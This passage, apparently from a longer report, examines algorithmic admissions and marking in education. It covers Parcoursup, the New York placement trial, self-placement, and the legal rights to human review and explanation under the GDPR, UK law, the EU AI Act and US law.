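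The Conseil constitutionnel's *Decision no. 2020-834 QPC of 3 April 2020* (2020) upheld most of the secrecy. The constitutional court accepted that a committee's software settings are hard to separate from its assessment of applicants, and that keeping them confidential protects the committee's independence. It also thought applicants knew enough beforehand, since the platform shows them the knowledge and skills each programme expects and the general criteria it uses.

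However, it saw no good reason for secrecy once the year's admissions were over. Each institution must then publish the criteria it used and state how far it relied on algorithms, but it doesn't have to publish the tool itself.

The court was clear that committees could not leave the ranking to software. The committee and then the head of the institution must assess the merits of each application, so no decision may rest exclusively on an algorithm. This was one of the court's reasons for tolerating the secrecy. But the court described what the law requires and didn't investigate how committees behave. If six people spend two hours each approving a computer's ranking of 3,000 applicants, they have about 14 seconds per applicant between them. If a committee said it had assessed everyone, an outsider would find that hard to disprove without seeing how many positions it had changed.

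Both sides presented the ruling as a victory. In press releases, the students' union UNEF welcomed the end of opacity (UNEF, *Parcoursup*, 2020), and the ministry welcomed confirmation that the system was constitutional (MESRI, *Parcoursup*, 2020). For applicants, the weakness of the compromise is its timing, because a pupil who learns after the summer that mathematics counted for 40% can't repeat her final school year. The report may help next year's applicants if the committee keeps the same weights.

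### Holding and releasing offers

Parcoursup sent its first answers on 2 June in 2026. Applicants had 48 hours to respond to an offer and could accept only one at a time, but they could keep that offer while they waited for others. Mathieu, a 17-year-old interviewed for Boursorama's *Accepté, refusé ou en attente... les premiers résultats tombent sur Parcoursup* (2026), had received one offer and seven refusals from 20 applications and was still waiting on the other twelve. The offer wasn't from his first choice, but he was well placed on several waiting lists.

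Suppose Léa has an offer to study history and is first on the waiting list for law, which she prefers. She accepts history and waits. A week later someone gives up a law place and the platform offers it to her. When she accepts, she releases her history place, which goes to Karim, who is first on the history waiting list. He may release a place in turn.

If the platform had asked for a ranked list in advance, Léa would have put law first and history second. Deferred acceptance, the matching procedure described earlier, would have processed the same releases in seconds and assigned her the law place she waited a week to get.

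The two procedures don't always lead to the same places, though. Suppose that law, history and politics have one place each, and three applicants have these preferences:

| Applicant | First choice | Second choice | Programme that ranks the applicant first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Léa | Law | History | History |
| Karim | History | Politics | Politics |
| Inès | Politics | Law | Law |

Léa's first choice is law, Karim's is history and Inès's is politics, but each programme ranks that applicant second. On the first day, all three get an offer from their second choice and go to the top of the waiting list for their first. They all accept and wait. Each is waiting for a place that another holds, so nobody releases one and they all end up with their second choice. If they submit ranked lists and the algorithm starts from the applicants' preferences, each applies to their first choice. Nobody competes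 for the same place, so they all get their first choice.

Such deadlocks seem to be rare in large systems. In 1999, Alvin Roth and Elliott Peranson found that in the American scheme that matches new doctors to hospitals, only about one applicant in a thousand was affected by whether the algorithm started from the applicants or from the hospitals. France's figures could be different, but delay probably affects far more people than deadlock does. In 2026, about 604,000 French final-year pupils received at least one offer. They averaged between five and six each, so at least 2.4 million offers had to be released for other candidates. Boursorama's *Parcoursup* (2026) reported that 126,652 of 872,000 candidates still had no offer when the main phase ended in July, up from 103,582 a year earlier.

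A ranked list requires an applicant to compare programmes that may never admit her. Under Parcoursup, Léa can visit the history department once she knows she has a place there, and she may change her mind about law. The economists Julien Grenet, YingHua He and Dorothea Kübler studied a German system in which offers also arrive over time, and found in 2022 that applicants were more likely to accept an early offer than a comparable later one. They think this is because learning about a programme takes effort, and applicants make that effort for programmes that have already offered them a place. If so, the order in which offers arrive influences applicants' choices.

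If an algorithm starts from applicants' preferences and lets them rank as many programmes as they like, no applicant can do better by misreporting what she wants. APB lost this advantage of ranked lists because it also used applicants' preferences to decide their priority, so Chloé had to think tactically.

Parcoursup has since combined the two approaches. Between 5 and 8 June 2026, applicants had to rank the waiting-list applications they wanted to keep. When an offer arrives from one of them, the platform drops those ranked below it. This releases places faster, but an applicant who changes her mind after 8 June may already have given up the programme she now prefers.

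### The plan to replace Parcoursup

Parcoursup had a record 1,046,000 candidates in 2026, about 66,000 more than the year before, according to LaLIST's *Rapport : Parcoursup 2026* (2026). Of the final-year pupils who applied, 91.5% received at least one offer. Clubic calculates that about 56,000 received none. Regional commissions look for places for these pupils case by case, but only if the pupils ask. In a survey, 72% of pupils said they were satisfied with the programme that admitted them.

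Despite these results, pupils and students began protesting in mid-September, and at the height of the movement the government counted more than 1,000 disrupted secondary schools. On 26 October it announced that a new system would replace Parcoursup in 2028 (Ministère de l'Education nationale, *Remplacement de la plateforme Parcoursup, plafonnement du nombre d'élèves par classe*, 2026). For 2027 it promised to make every programme's criteria public and comprehensible and to explain every refusal. Boero's *Les lycéens ont gagné* (2026) reports that applicants will see the previous year's criteria and their weightings.

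Showing applicants the weights before they apply would fix part of what the 2020 ruling did not address. By then they could no longer change most of their school marks, but they could choose programmes that value what they are good at.

The replacement is uncertain. Boursorama's *Mobilisation de la jeunesse* (2026) reports that it needs a new law shortly before a presidential election, and that the main youth unions walked out of the reform committee in early November because far-right members of parliament were taking part. In early December, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu promised further announcements for students on the 7th, according to Journal du Net's *Sébastien Lecornu promet des annonces pour les lycéens et les étudiants* (2026).

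The unions also want 250,000 more places in higher education. The government had offered 20,000 by late November, and no allocation rule can make up the difference. When the first results came out in June, the education minister, Édouard Geffray, defended Parcoursup by saying that it sorts nobody and that each programme chooses its own students. He was right that committees rank the applicants, but the government sets the quotas and has a large say in the number of places. A refused applicant who wants to hold someone responsible may have to deal with both the committees and the government.

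### The New York placement trial

Scarcity matters less in American course placement, which depends on a forecast about the student and not on competition for seats.

Colleges have traditionally used a short placement test to predict how students would do in college-level courses. Judith Scott-Clayton, Peter Crosta and Clive Belfield estimated in 2014 that such tests seriously misplaced about a quarter of students in mathematics and a third in English. Most of the errors put students in remedial courses when they would have done well in college-level ones.

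Elisabeth Barnett and colleagues tested algorithmic placement at seven State University of New York community colleges and published the main results in *Who Should Take College-Level Courses?* (2020). For each college, they used earlier students' records to build a model that predicted a student's chance of getting at least a C in the college-level course. The models combined placement test scores with high school grades and other information, such as the time since a student had left school. Staff at each college then chose the thresholds after seeing estimates of how many students would qualify and how many of those would pass.

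The researchers randomly assigned nearly 13,000 students who entered between autumn 2016 and autumn 2017 to either the usual placement by test score or placement by the algorithm. In mathematics, the algorithm moved 16% of its group up to a college-level course and 10% down to a remedial one, compared with where the test alone would have put them. In English, it moved 44% up and 7% down.

Because students in both groups had taken the test, the researchers could also identify which students in the comparison group the algorithm would have moved, and compare them with the students it did move. Students whom the algorithm moved up were 8 to 10 percentage points more likely to have completed the college-level course within three terms than similar students who had stayed in the lower placement, and those it moved down were 8 to 10 points less likely to have completed it than similar students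 who had stayed in the higher one. A follow-up by Elizabeth Kopko and colleagues found that both effects persisted over several years.

In English, where the algorithm moved many more students up than down, the whole group it placed was still 5.3 points ahead after three terms. In mathematics, an early advantage disappeared because losses for some students largely offset gains for others. As a rough calculation, if 16% of students gain nine points and 10% lose nine, the average gain is only about half a point.

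Students did worse when a better forecast moved them down, which is possible because the model predicted whether a student would pass the college-level course, not whether the remedial course would help her. Suppose a student has a 45% chance of passing college-level mathematics if she enters it directly, and a 60% chance if she finishes a remedial course first. Only 60% of students like her finish the remedial course and go on to the next one, since others fail it, run out of money or leave. Her overall chance by that route is therefore 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. A college with a threshold of 50% would place her in the remedial course and make her less likely to pass college-level mathematics, even though its forecast was accurate.

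The trial therefore supports sending more students straight to college-level courses at least as strongly as it supports using algorithms. Better prediction did contribute to the results. In a 2021 analysis of the same experiment, Peter Bergman, Elizabeth Kopko and Julio Rodriguez found that the models predicted performance better than the tests did, and that the colleges placed many more students in college-level courses without lowering pass rates. But a college could also have placed more students in these courses by lowering the pass mark on its old test, and no group in the trial tried this.

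### Letting students place themselves

Directed self-placement lets students choose their own course level, whereas in the New York trial the college decided for both groups. A college using this method first describes the courses, often with sample readings or assignments, asks students to reflect on their experience, and gives them advice. Daniel Royer and Roger Gilles introduced it for first-year writing at Grand Valley State University in Michigan in 1996, and many writing programmes have since adopted versions of it.

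Much of the early evidence came from single universities that reported pass rates or student satisfaction. Without a comparison group, these figures can't show whether the students would have done better or worse if a test had placed them. Holly Kosiewicz and Federick Ngo had better evidence from a Californian community college that let students choose their own mathematics course for a time. In *Giving Community College Students Choice* (2020), they found that self-placement improved results on the whole, but the benefits seem to have gone mainly to men and to white and Asian students.

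Letting students choose their own placement raises a serious worry, because two students with the same record may differ in confidence. A woman who has often heard that mathematics isn't for her may choose a remedial course she doesn't need. A test or an algorithm wouldn't make her placement depend on her confidence.

Since 2014, most recent graduates of Florida's public high schools have been free to skip both the placement test and remedial courses at the state's colleges, which must advise them on their options. Toby Park-Gaghan and colleagues found in 2020 that a larger share of new students completed introductory college-level courses after the change, and that Black and Hispanic students gained more than white students.

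Pass rates within those courses can fall even as more students pass. If 40 of 100 new students take college-level mathematics and 28 pass, the pass rate is 70%. If 70 take it and 42 pass, the rate drops to 60%, but 14 more students earn the credit. A lecturer would notice more failures but might not see that fewer students had got stuck before reaching her course. Florida redesigned its remedial courses and advising at the same time, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from choice.

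### When a better forecast should decide

A defender of algorithmic placement could say that students want to pass more than they want to choose their own placement. A new student has never taken a college course, while the model uses data from thousands of people who have. If its forecast is better than her guess, she may lose a term and some money by overruling it, and the freedom to make that mistake has little value.

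This argument would be stronger if the models predicted which placement helps a student most. The New York results suggest that placing students by their predicted chance of passing can harm those sent to remedial courses. A college could instead try to estimate the effect of each placement, but it would need evidence from students with similar records who took different courses, ideally assigned at random.

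The student also knows things that aren't in the model's data. She may have got poor grades while working a night job that she has since left, or she may have a newborn to look after this term. Such facts could make her chance of passing much higher or lower than that of other students with the same record.

Even with a perfect forecast, someone would still have to decide what to risk. With a 57% chance of passing, one student might go straight into the college-level course because a remedial term would delay her degree. Another might take the remedial course because failing could lose her a scholarship. A college that sets a threshold of 60% makes the same choice for both by placing them in the remedial course, but the students bear the consequences.

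A college could give the student a forecast and still let her decide. It could tell her that 57 of every 100 people with a record like hers passed the course, and explain how those who took the remedial course first had done. That would correct some overconfidence and some of the underconfidence that makes self-placement unequal. It might also steer students, especially if an adviser presents 57% as a warning to one and as encouragement to another. No trial on the scale of New York's seems to have compared this arrangement with placement by algorithm, so the claim that it would work as well is still a guess.

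Colleges may have reason to overrule students where a failure would hurt other people, as on a nursing placement with patients. Failing first-year mathematics rarely hurts anyone else. If a student has a 5% chance of passing and still wants to try, the college could require her to talk to an adviser before she enrols, which would take half an hour of her time instead of the term a required remedial course would take.

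## Legal rights to human review, reasons and appeal

Universities mostly decide for themselves whether a student can talk to someone about a mark or a placement, but the law sometimes requires them to allow it. In Europe, data protection law can entitle a student to have a person reconsider a decision made by a computer program. Education law, however, often stops courts and complaints bodies from considering whether a mark was right.

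### When European law restricts automated decisions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, governs the use of personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), ruled in 2017 that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them are the candidate's personal data. The case concerned Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland who had failed an exam and wanted to see his script. Under the ruling, Nowak could ask for a correction if someone had mixed up two candidates' scripts, but he couldn't use the right of correction to change his wrong answers.

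Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) divides the rule into three conditions, all of which must hold:

1. There is a decision.
2. It is based solely on automated processing. This includes profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate things such as a person's performance, interests or behaviour.
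3. It has legal effects for the person or affects her in a similarly significant way.

If all three conditions hold, the decision is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by national or EU law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

None of the GDPR's exceptions allowing automated decisions fits essay marking easily. A university would struggle to argue that it needs a program to mark sixty essays when lecturers have always done it. Consent has to be free, and a student who has to agree to machine marking to graduate has little choice. A government could pass a law authorising automated marks or admissions, but the law would have to protect the people affected. Even then, the university would have to satisfy the GDPR's general principles, such as accuracy and fairness, which Norway's regulator relied on in 2020 against the International Baccalaureate.

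Where the contract or consent exception applies, the person has at least the right to obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. The CJEU reads the exception for decisions authorised by law as requiring these protections too.

The court also called Article 22 a "prohibition in principle", so it applies even if nobody invokes it. Lawyers had disagreed about this. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) cites a 2021 article by Luca Tosoni whose title describes the rule as a right to object. If it were a right to object, a university could let a model mark 400 essays and deal only with the students who complained, whereas under a prohibition it needs an exception before the model marks any essays.

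### When a score is the decision

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held about her. It told her the score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that it only supplied information and its clients made the decisions.

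The CJEU rejected this defence. It found the word "decision" broad enough to include a probability score, at least where the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, a bank almost always refused the loan if the score was too low. The CJEU therefore treated SCHUFA's calculation itself as an automated decision.

Otherwise, there would have been a gap in OQ's legal protection. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but wouldn't have owed her that information, because it hadn't made the decision. The bank might have owed it to her, but generally wouldn't have had it.

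A student could face the same gap if her university bought its marking from a company. Suppose the company's software gives the history essay 69 and the university records the company's marks in 98 cases out of 100. The company could no longer say that it only suggests marks. The legal position would be less clear if the score were a small part of a larger calculation, such as the score for an admissions essay that counts for 10% of an applicant's total. That score could still decide whether an applicant near the threshold is admitted, and the court set no percentage at which a score becomes a decision.

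The judgment is harder to apply when a lecturer runs the model herself, because one university then both produces the score and records the mark. The question becomes whether she decided anything. The data protection regulator in Hamburg nevertheless applied the judgment to artificial intelligence more widely. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that, on the day of the ruling, the regulator said AI systems often prepare decisions in much the way credit agencies do.

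### Whether Article 22 grants a right to an explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR lists human intervention, the chance to express a view and the chance to contest an automated decision. It doesn't mention an explanation, though people often say it entitles them to one. The phrase "to obtain an explanation" appears only in recital 71, part of the introductory text that courts use to interpret the regulation but that doesn't create rights by itself. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued, partly on this basis, that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation of individual decisions.

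The CJEU has since found such a right in Article 15(1)(h) of the regulation, which lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions covered by Article 22. An Austrian woman used it after a mobile phone company refused her a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her credit standing as too low. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (Recent-ecl, 2025) notes that her credit score was good.

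*Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the judgment, explains that the credit agency had to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the woman it had assessed could understand which of her data it had used and how. One way is to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because most people couldn't make sense of it. A company that wants to protect a trade secret has to show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

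The common claim cites the wrong article of the GDPR but is close to right about the result. The blog post *Right to explanation* treats the ruling as confirmation that the GDPR contains the right. Which article contains it still matters in practice, because a student has to ask for the information and can be sure of getting it only if the decision was solely automated. If a lecturer really decided the mark, the ruling may not help the student.

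Universities that mark with language models may find it hard to explain what was "actually applied". If a student asks why she got 69, the reasons the model writes afterwards may not be the ones that produced the mark, so passing them on might not meet the court's requirement. The university could get better evidence by changing the essay and running the model again. Suppose the mark falls to 64 if the university removes the section on contrary evidence, but stays at 69 if it removes only the footnotes. The student would then know that the section raised her mark and the footnotes did not, but not why the section was worth five marks rather than eight.

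### Britain's new rules

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has since replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox points out in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that they don't apply to earlier decisions.

A British university can now let a program make significant decisions by itself without consent, a contract or a special law, although it still needs one of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data. Article 22C requires the university to give students information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, describing this as a change from a prohibition with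 exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards. A British university can therefore start automated marking and deal with students' objections afterwards, whereas an EU university has to justify it before starting.

Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or ethnic origin. Marking a history essay would rarely involve such data, but admissions could, because applicants write about illness and faith in their personal statements. A university that let software reject applicants based partly on these statements might need their explicit consent or a specific legal basis with a substantial public interest.

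The new rules apply only to significant decisions. The ICO published draft guidance on this in March 2026, and the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) lists awarding grades among the things that may have a significant effect. A weekly quiz worth 1% probably doesn't, but a mark that keeps someone out of a master's course probably does. If an organisation can't confidently tell which people a type of decision will affect significantly, the ICO advises in its draft that it protect all of them. This advice suits marking because a department can't know in June which of its students will need a First in September.

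A program must also make a judgement of its own. The ICO says, for example, that when a business decides in advance which payment cards it accepts and a machine applies that rule, a person has made the decision. The same seems true when a scanner applies an examiner's answer key to a multiple-choice paper, but a language model that marks an essay is clearly making a judgement. A published admissions formula is somewhere between the two, since people chose the rule but the total is also an evaluation of the applicant.

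### What meaningful human involvement requires

Everything then depends on the lecturer. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and tells organisations to consider how far the decision relies on profiling. It doesn't define the phrase further, so the best available account is the ICO's draft. The person involved should:

- assess the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome,
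- be able to influence the outcome,
- have the discretion and authority to change it,
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks, and
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The last condition seems to require a lecturer to read the essay. If she approves a spreadsheet of sixty marks without opening any of the work, she has the authority to change a 69 but no reason to think it should be a 72. An older ICO blog post similarly says that reviewers should not "routinely" apply the system's recommendation.

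Under the draft, designing the system doesn't count as human involvement, because it happens long before anyone makes a decision about a particular person. Entering the data doesn't count either, which would weaken Ofqual's claim in 2020 that teachers had taken part in the decisions by ranking their pupils. Spot checks are not enough, since no human is involved in the unchecked decisions, so the random re-marking that Huq recommends wouldn't count as involvement in the other students' marks.

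Human involvement has to come before the university applies the decision. If someone looks at the essay only after the student complains, the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) calls this human intervention, one of the safeguards for solely automated decisions. This reviewer needs the same authority and competence as someone involved before the decision, and must consider any new evidence from the student as well as the original data. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by London's local government technology office and the law firm Shoosmiths, also distinguishes human review that can determine whether the rules on solely automated decisions apply from human review that those rules can require.

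The university must also explain the particular decision, and a general privacy notice isn't enough. The ICO wants the explanation to include the factors that contributed to the result. The university should give the student this explanation with the decision, along with instructions for challenging it. It has one month to respond to a challenge, or three if the case is complex.

The rules are not yet settled. The consultation on the ICO's draft guidance on automated decisions closed in May 2026, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the final version would follow that summer. In November, however, the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* still referred to the guidance as forthcoming. The ICO must also write a statutory code on the subject, which courts will have to take into account, but Mondaq doesn't expect it to take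 effect before 2027. Article 22D also lets ministers specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement, subject to a vote in Parliament.

In the meantime, universities can't assume that any human contact is enough. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply the requirement inconsistently. According to Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Expectations for AI-Enabled Online Advertising*, the regulator repeated in a November report on advertising that some human involvement doesn't necessarily take a decision outside the rules. The law mostly leaves open whether a reviewer who meets all five conditions would notice a wrong mark.

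The rule for school exams in England is simpler. Ofqual said in its 2024 approach to AI that exam boards could not use AI as the sole marker of students' work, because its regulations require human judgement in marking. It was also concerned about bias, inaccuracy and transparency. But Ofqual doesn't regulate degrees, so a university essay may not need a human marker.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems themselves, whereas the GDPR regulates decisions about people. The Act's heaviest duties apply to uses it classes as high-risk. Four of these are in education: deciding on admission or assigning people to institutions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and detecting cheating in tests. Essay marking, admissions ranking and placement into remedial mathematics appear to count as high-risk, even where a person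 makes the final decision.

Article 6(3) exempts systems that don't materially influence the outcome, including those that do only narrow procedural or preparatory work. Software that sorts scanned scripts by question number would probably be exempt. The Act's introductory text gives the example of a program that checks whether a teacher's finished marks depart from her usual pattern, so that someone can look at the anomalies.

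A university would struggle to argue that a suggested mark is merely preparatory if the lecturer usually adopts it. The exemption also never covers a system that profiles people, and scoring an essay might count as profiling if the score evaluates a student's ability. The Act borrows the GDPR's definition of profiling, which neither lists academic performance as an example nor excludes it.

For high-risk systems, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override it. Article 26 requires the deployer, here the university, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to tell students that it is using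 the system to make or help make decisions about them.

A department that marks with an ordinary chatbot could have both sets of duties. Under Article 25, an organisation that uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose can become its provider. The university would then need technical documentation, which a lecturer who pastes essays into ChatGPT is unlikely to have prepared.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on a high-risk AI system's output, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they believe have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it. *Right to explanation* therefore raises the question of what Article 86 adds after the Dun & Bradstreet ruling.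 It is probably most useful when a person makes the decision with the help of a system's output. For example, a student whose lecturer read the essay, saw the model's mark of 69 and agreed with it can't be sure of an explanation under the GDPR, but could ask for one under Article 86.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that someone be able to override the system, but the student still couldn't demand that anyone reconsider her mark. The Act mostly deals with the marker's control over the system rather than the student's.

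These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in amendments that entered into force that July. They now start on 2 December 2027 for education and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 86 depends on the same classification, so students probably can't make much use of it before December 2027 either.

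### American state laws

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. A federal law, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act, lets students see their records and ask for corrections. Courts have read the right of correction narrowly. A student can use it to fix a 69 that the registrar typed as a 59, but not to argue that the 69 should have been a 72.

Colorado passed the broadest state law on AI decisions in 2024. It covered decisions about enrolment and educational opportunities, and would have let a person appeal an adverse decision to a human reviewer where technically feasible. Legislators postponed the law, then replaced it in 2026 before it took effect. The replacement is narrower but also covers education, and is due to start in January 2027.

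California's privacy regulator has rules on automated decisions that businesses must follow from January 2027. They cover admission to academic programmes and the award of credentials such as degrees. They define human involvement much as the ICO does: the person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. But the rules bind only for-profit businesses above a certain size, so they might help an applicant to a commercial coding school but not applicants to Berkeley or Stanford.

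Minnesota's privacy law goes further by letting people question the result of profiling, learn the reason for it and, if feasible, find out what they could have done to get a different decision. Colleges have until July 2029 to comply, and the law exempts government bodies.

California and Illinois also require community college courses to have a qualified human instructor. That may discourage colleges from handing everything to software, but the requirement doesn't specify who must mark the essays. No state law now in force appears to give American students a right to have a person review a mark that software gave their essay. Their best chance of getting such a review is probably the university's own appeals procedure.

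### Why appeals rarely reopen a mark

Universities rarely consider whether a mark was right when they decide an appeal. A British university will typically hear an appeal if it departed from its procedures, if the marker was biased, or if the student had a good reason for not mentioning an illness earlier, but disagreeing with the marker is not a ground.

Students in England and Wales who have exhausted their university's procedures can take a complaint to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA). The Higher Education Act 2004 excludes complaints from the OIA's scheme to the extent that they concern academic judgement. The OIA applies that term only to matters on which an academic expert's opinion is essential, such as what mark an essay deserves. It can look into whether a department followed its own marking policy, because that is a question of fact.

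The English courts make a similar distinction. In *Clark v University of Lincolnshire and Humberside* (2000), the Court of Appeal allowed a student to sue her university for breaking its own rules, but said that courts should not decide what mark or class a student ought to get. A judge who disagreed with two examiners would only be adding a third opinion, with less expertise in the subject.

American courts are equally reluctant to override academic decisions. Scott Ewing was in a six-year programme at the University of Michigan that combined undergraduate and medical studies. In 1981 he failed a required national exam with the lowest score in the programme's short history. The university dismissed him and refused to let him retake the exam, although it had let other students retake it after failing. In *Regents of the University of Michigan v. Ewing* (1985), the Supreme Court unanimously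 upheld the dismissal. It said judges should override an academic decision only if it departs so far from accepted norms that it shows those responsible "did not actually exercise professional judgment".

Courts scrutinize individual grades even less than dismissals. In 1990 a law student, Susan M., complained to New York's highest court that a professor had unreasonably given her no credit for an exam answer. The court held that she was challenging the professor's evaluation of her work, and declined to review the complaint.

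Courts have good reasons to defer to academic judgement. If every student on 69 could ask a court for a 70, universities would spend their time in litigation, and the students with money for lawyers would gain most. But deference means that a student usually gets only one expert's judgement of her work, or two if the university uses a second marker. Protecting that judgement from outside review is fair only if a person actually made it.

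### When no academic has judged the work

If a model marks an essay and nobody reads it, a university might still call the mark academic judgement. The Higher Education Act 2004 excludes "matters of academic judgment" from the student complaints it covers, and on this reading the mark an essay deserves is such a matter whether a person or a model decides it. The student could complain that the department broke its marking policy, but not about the mark itself.

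The university could add that its academics exercised their judgement earlier, when they wrote the criteria, tested the model and decided to rely on it. This argument works for a multiple-choice exam. When the examiner decides that B is the right answer to question 12, she settles the credit for everyone who will choose B, and scanning the answers requires no further judgement. An essay is different because nobody can judge it before the student has written it. A lecturer who tells a model to reward originality hasn't decided whether a particular student's argument is original.

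The exclusion probably limits what an outside body can order. The OIA couldn't say that the essay deserved 72, because that would need an expert opinion of its own. It could find that no academic had formed an opinion, and recommend that the university have an academic mark the essay. The OIA makes factual findings like this all the time. The student would get a proper marking, but the mark might be 69 again.

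The test in *Ewing* fits this case unusually well, since a student whose essay no one read can say literally that those responsible did not exercise professional judgement. But Ewing had failed a standardised national exam, and the court deferred to the committee that had considered his whole record, not to whoever scored the exam. A university that dismissed a student after a committee meeting could ask for the same deference, even if a program had produced every mark the committee saw. No reported case in either country seems to have decided the point.

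### The Houston teachers' scores

A case about teachers gives some idea of how an American court might approach a score that nobody can check. Houston's school district rated its teachers with EVAAS, a value-added model from the software company SAS. The district wanted to keep no more than 15% of the teachers whom the model rated ineffective. SAS treated its method as a trade secret. The teachers couldn't reproduce their scores, and neither could their expert, who had limited access to the system under a court order. The district didn't check the scores.

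The district also couldn't easily correct a teacher's score, even when the complaint was valid. It had told teachers that changing one teacher's information would mean rerunning the analysis for the whole district, at great cost, and could change everyone else's scores.

In May 2017 a federal judge rejected the teachers' claim that the system was too irrational to be constitutional, reasoning that governments may use fairly crude methods. But he let them go to trial on their claim that the district had denied them due process by giving them no meaningful way to check their scores. The district settled that October and agreed not to use value-added scores to dismiss teachers as long as the scores remained unverifiable.

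The teachers lost their argument about the quality of the scores but made progress with their argument about control. They didn't have to prove that any score was wrong, which they couldn't have done without the information they were asking for.

Students would find the case harder to use. A trial court issued the ruling before the parties settled, so it doesn't bind other courts. The ruling also relied on the teachers' legal interest in keeping their jobs, and the Constitution protects such interests only against public bodies. In *Ewing*, the Supreme Court assumed without deciding that a student had a comparable interest in staying enrolled. An interest in getting 70 instead of 69 would be weaker still. But if a public university dismissed a student because of marks that could not be checked, the student's case would be much closer to the Houston teachers'.

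### A 69 under each set of rules

To see how the rules combine, suppose the British history department has a language model mark sixty essays in June 2026. The lecturer approves all the marks in ten minutes without reading any essays. One student gets 69 and the explanation that her essay "does not fully address contrary evidence". She thinks it does, on page six, and she needs a First for a master's course that starts in September.

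Her rights depend on what the lecturer did, as the table shows. It assumes that the mark affects her significantly.

| How the essay got its 69 | UK data protection law | GDPR in an EU country | AI Act, from December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model decided alone | Lawful, but a person must reconsider it if she asks | Unlawful unless an exception applies | Possible right to an explanation |
| The lecturer approved it without reading the essay | Probably the same | Probably the same | Possible right to an explanation |
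| The lecturer read the essay and agreed with the model | No right to a second look | Article 22 doesn't apply | Possible right to an explanation |
| The lecturer marked it without a model | No right to a second look | Article 22 doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |

The student's case is in the second row. The lecturer had the authority to change the mark but approved it without considering the essay, so under the ICO's draft the approval is unlikely to count as meaningful involvement. The student can then contest the mark and have a qualified person read page six. The university's rule against appeals on academic judgement shouldn't prevent this, because a university can't use its own regulations to remove a statutory right. She couldn't have demanded this reconsideration on the merits if a lecturer had marked the essay carelessly by hand.

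This seems odd but can be defended, because the student in the third row has already had a person judge her work, and the right to intervention gives the student in the second row the same. However, the rule also gives universities a reason to overstate a lecturer's involvement, since students lose the right if a lecturer was involved.

The law doesn't guarantee that she will get an answer in time. If she writes on 15 June, the university has until 15 July, or until 15 September if it can show that the case is complex. By then the master's course may have given her place to someone else. The ICO can't award her a First, and can at most make the university reconsider the essay properly.

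The student also has to find out which row of the table applies to her. The university must tell her if the decision was solely automated, but a department that believes its lecturer was involved won't think this duty applies. She can ask for her personal data and for information about any automated decisions, and the ICO advises organisations to record how a person took part in each one. If the department kept such a record, it would show sixty approvals in ten minutes. Without one, she could cite its absence in a complaint to the ICO, but she might have no other evidence that nobody read her essay.

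## Whether human reviewers catch machine errors

The right to have a person reread an essay helps a student only if that person is able and willing to disagree with the machine's mark. Rules that require human review depend on the reviewer noticing that a mark is wrong, feeling entitled to change it, and then changing it. Each step can fail separately. As a hypothetical example, if reviewers managed each step 80% of the time, they would correct only about half of the wrong marks (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51).

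Small errors are hard for even a careful reviewer to notice. Competent markers often differ by a few marks, so a lecturer who would have given the history essay 72 has no reason to be surprised by a 69. She could read every page, find the mark reasonable and approve it, and the student would miss a First.

### How a number affects the person who sees it

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward a number they have already seen. In a 1974 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, and then asked people what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median guess was 25% among people who had seen the 10 and 45% among those who had seen the 65, even though the wheel had no bearing on the answer. Similarly, a marker who sees an algorithm's grade of 69 before she reads an essay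 may give a grade closer to 69 than she otherwise would have, whatever she thinks of the algorithm.

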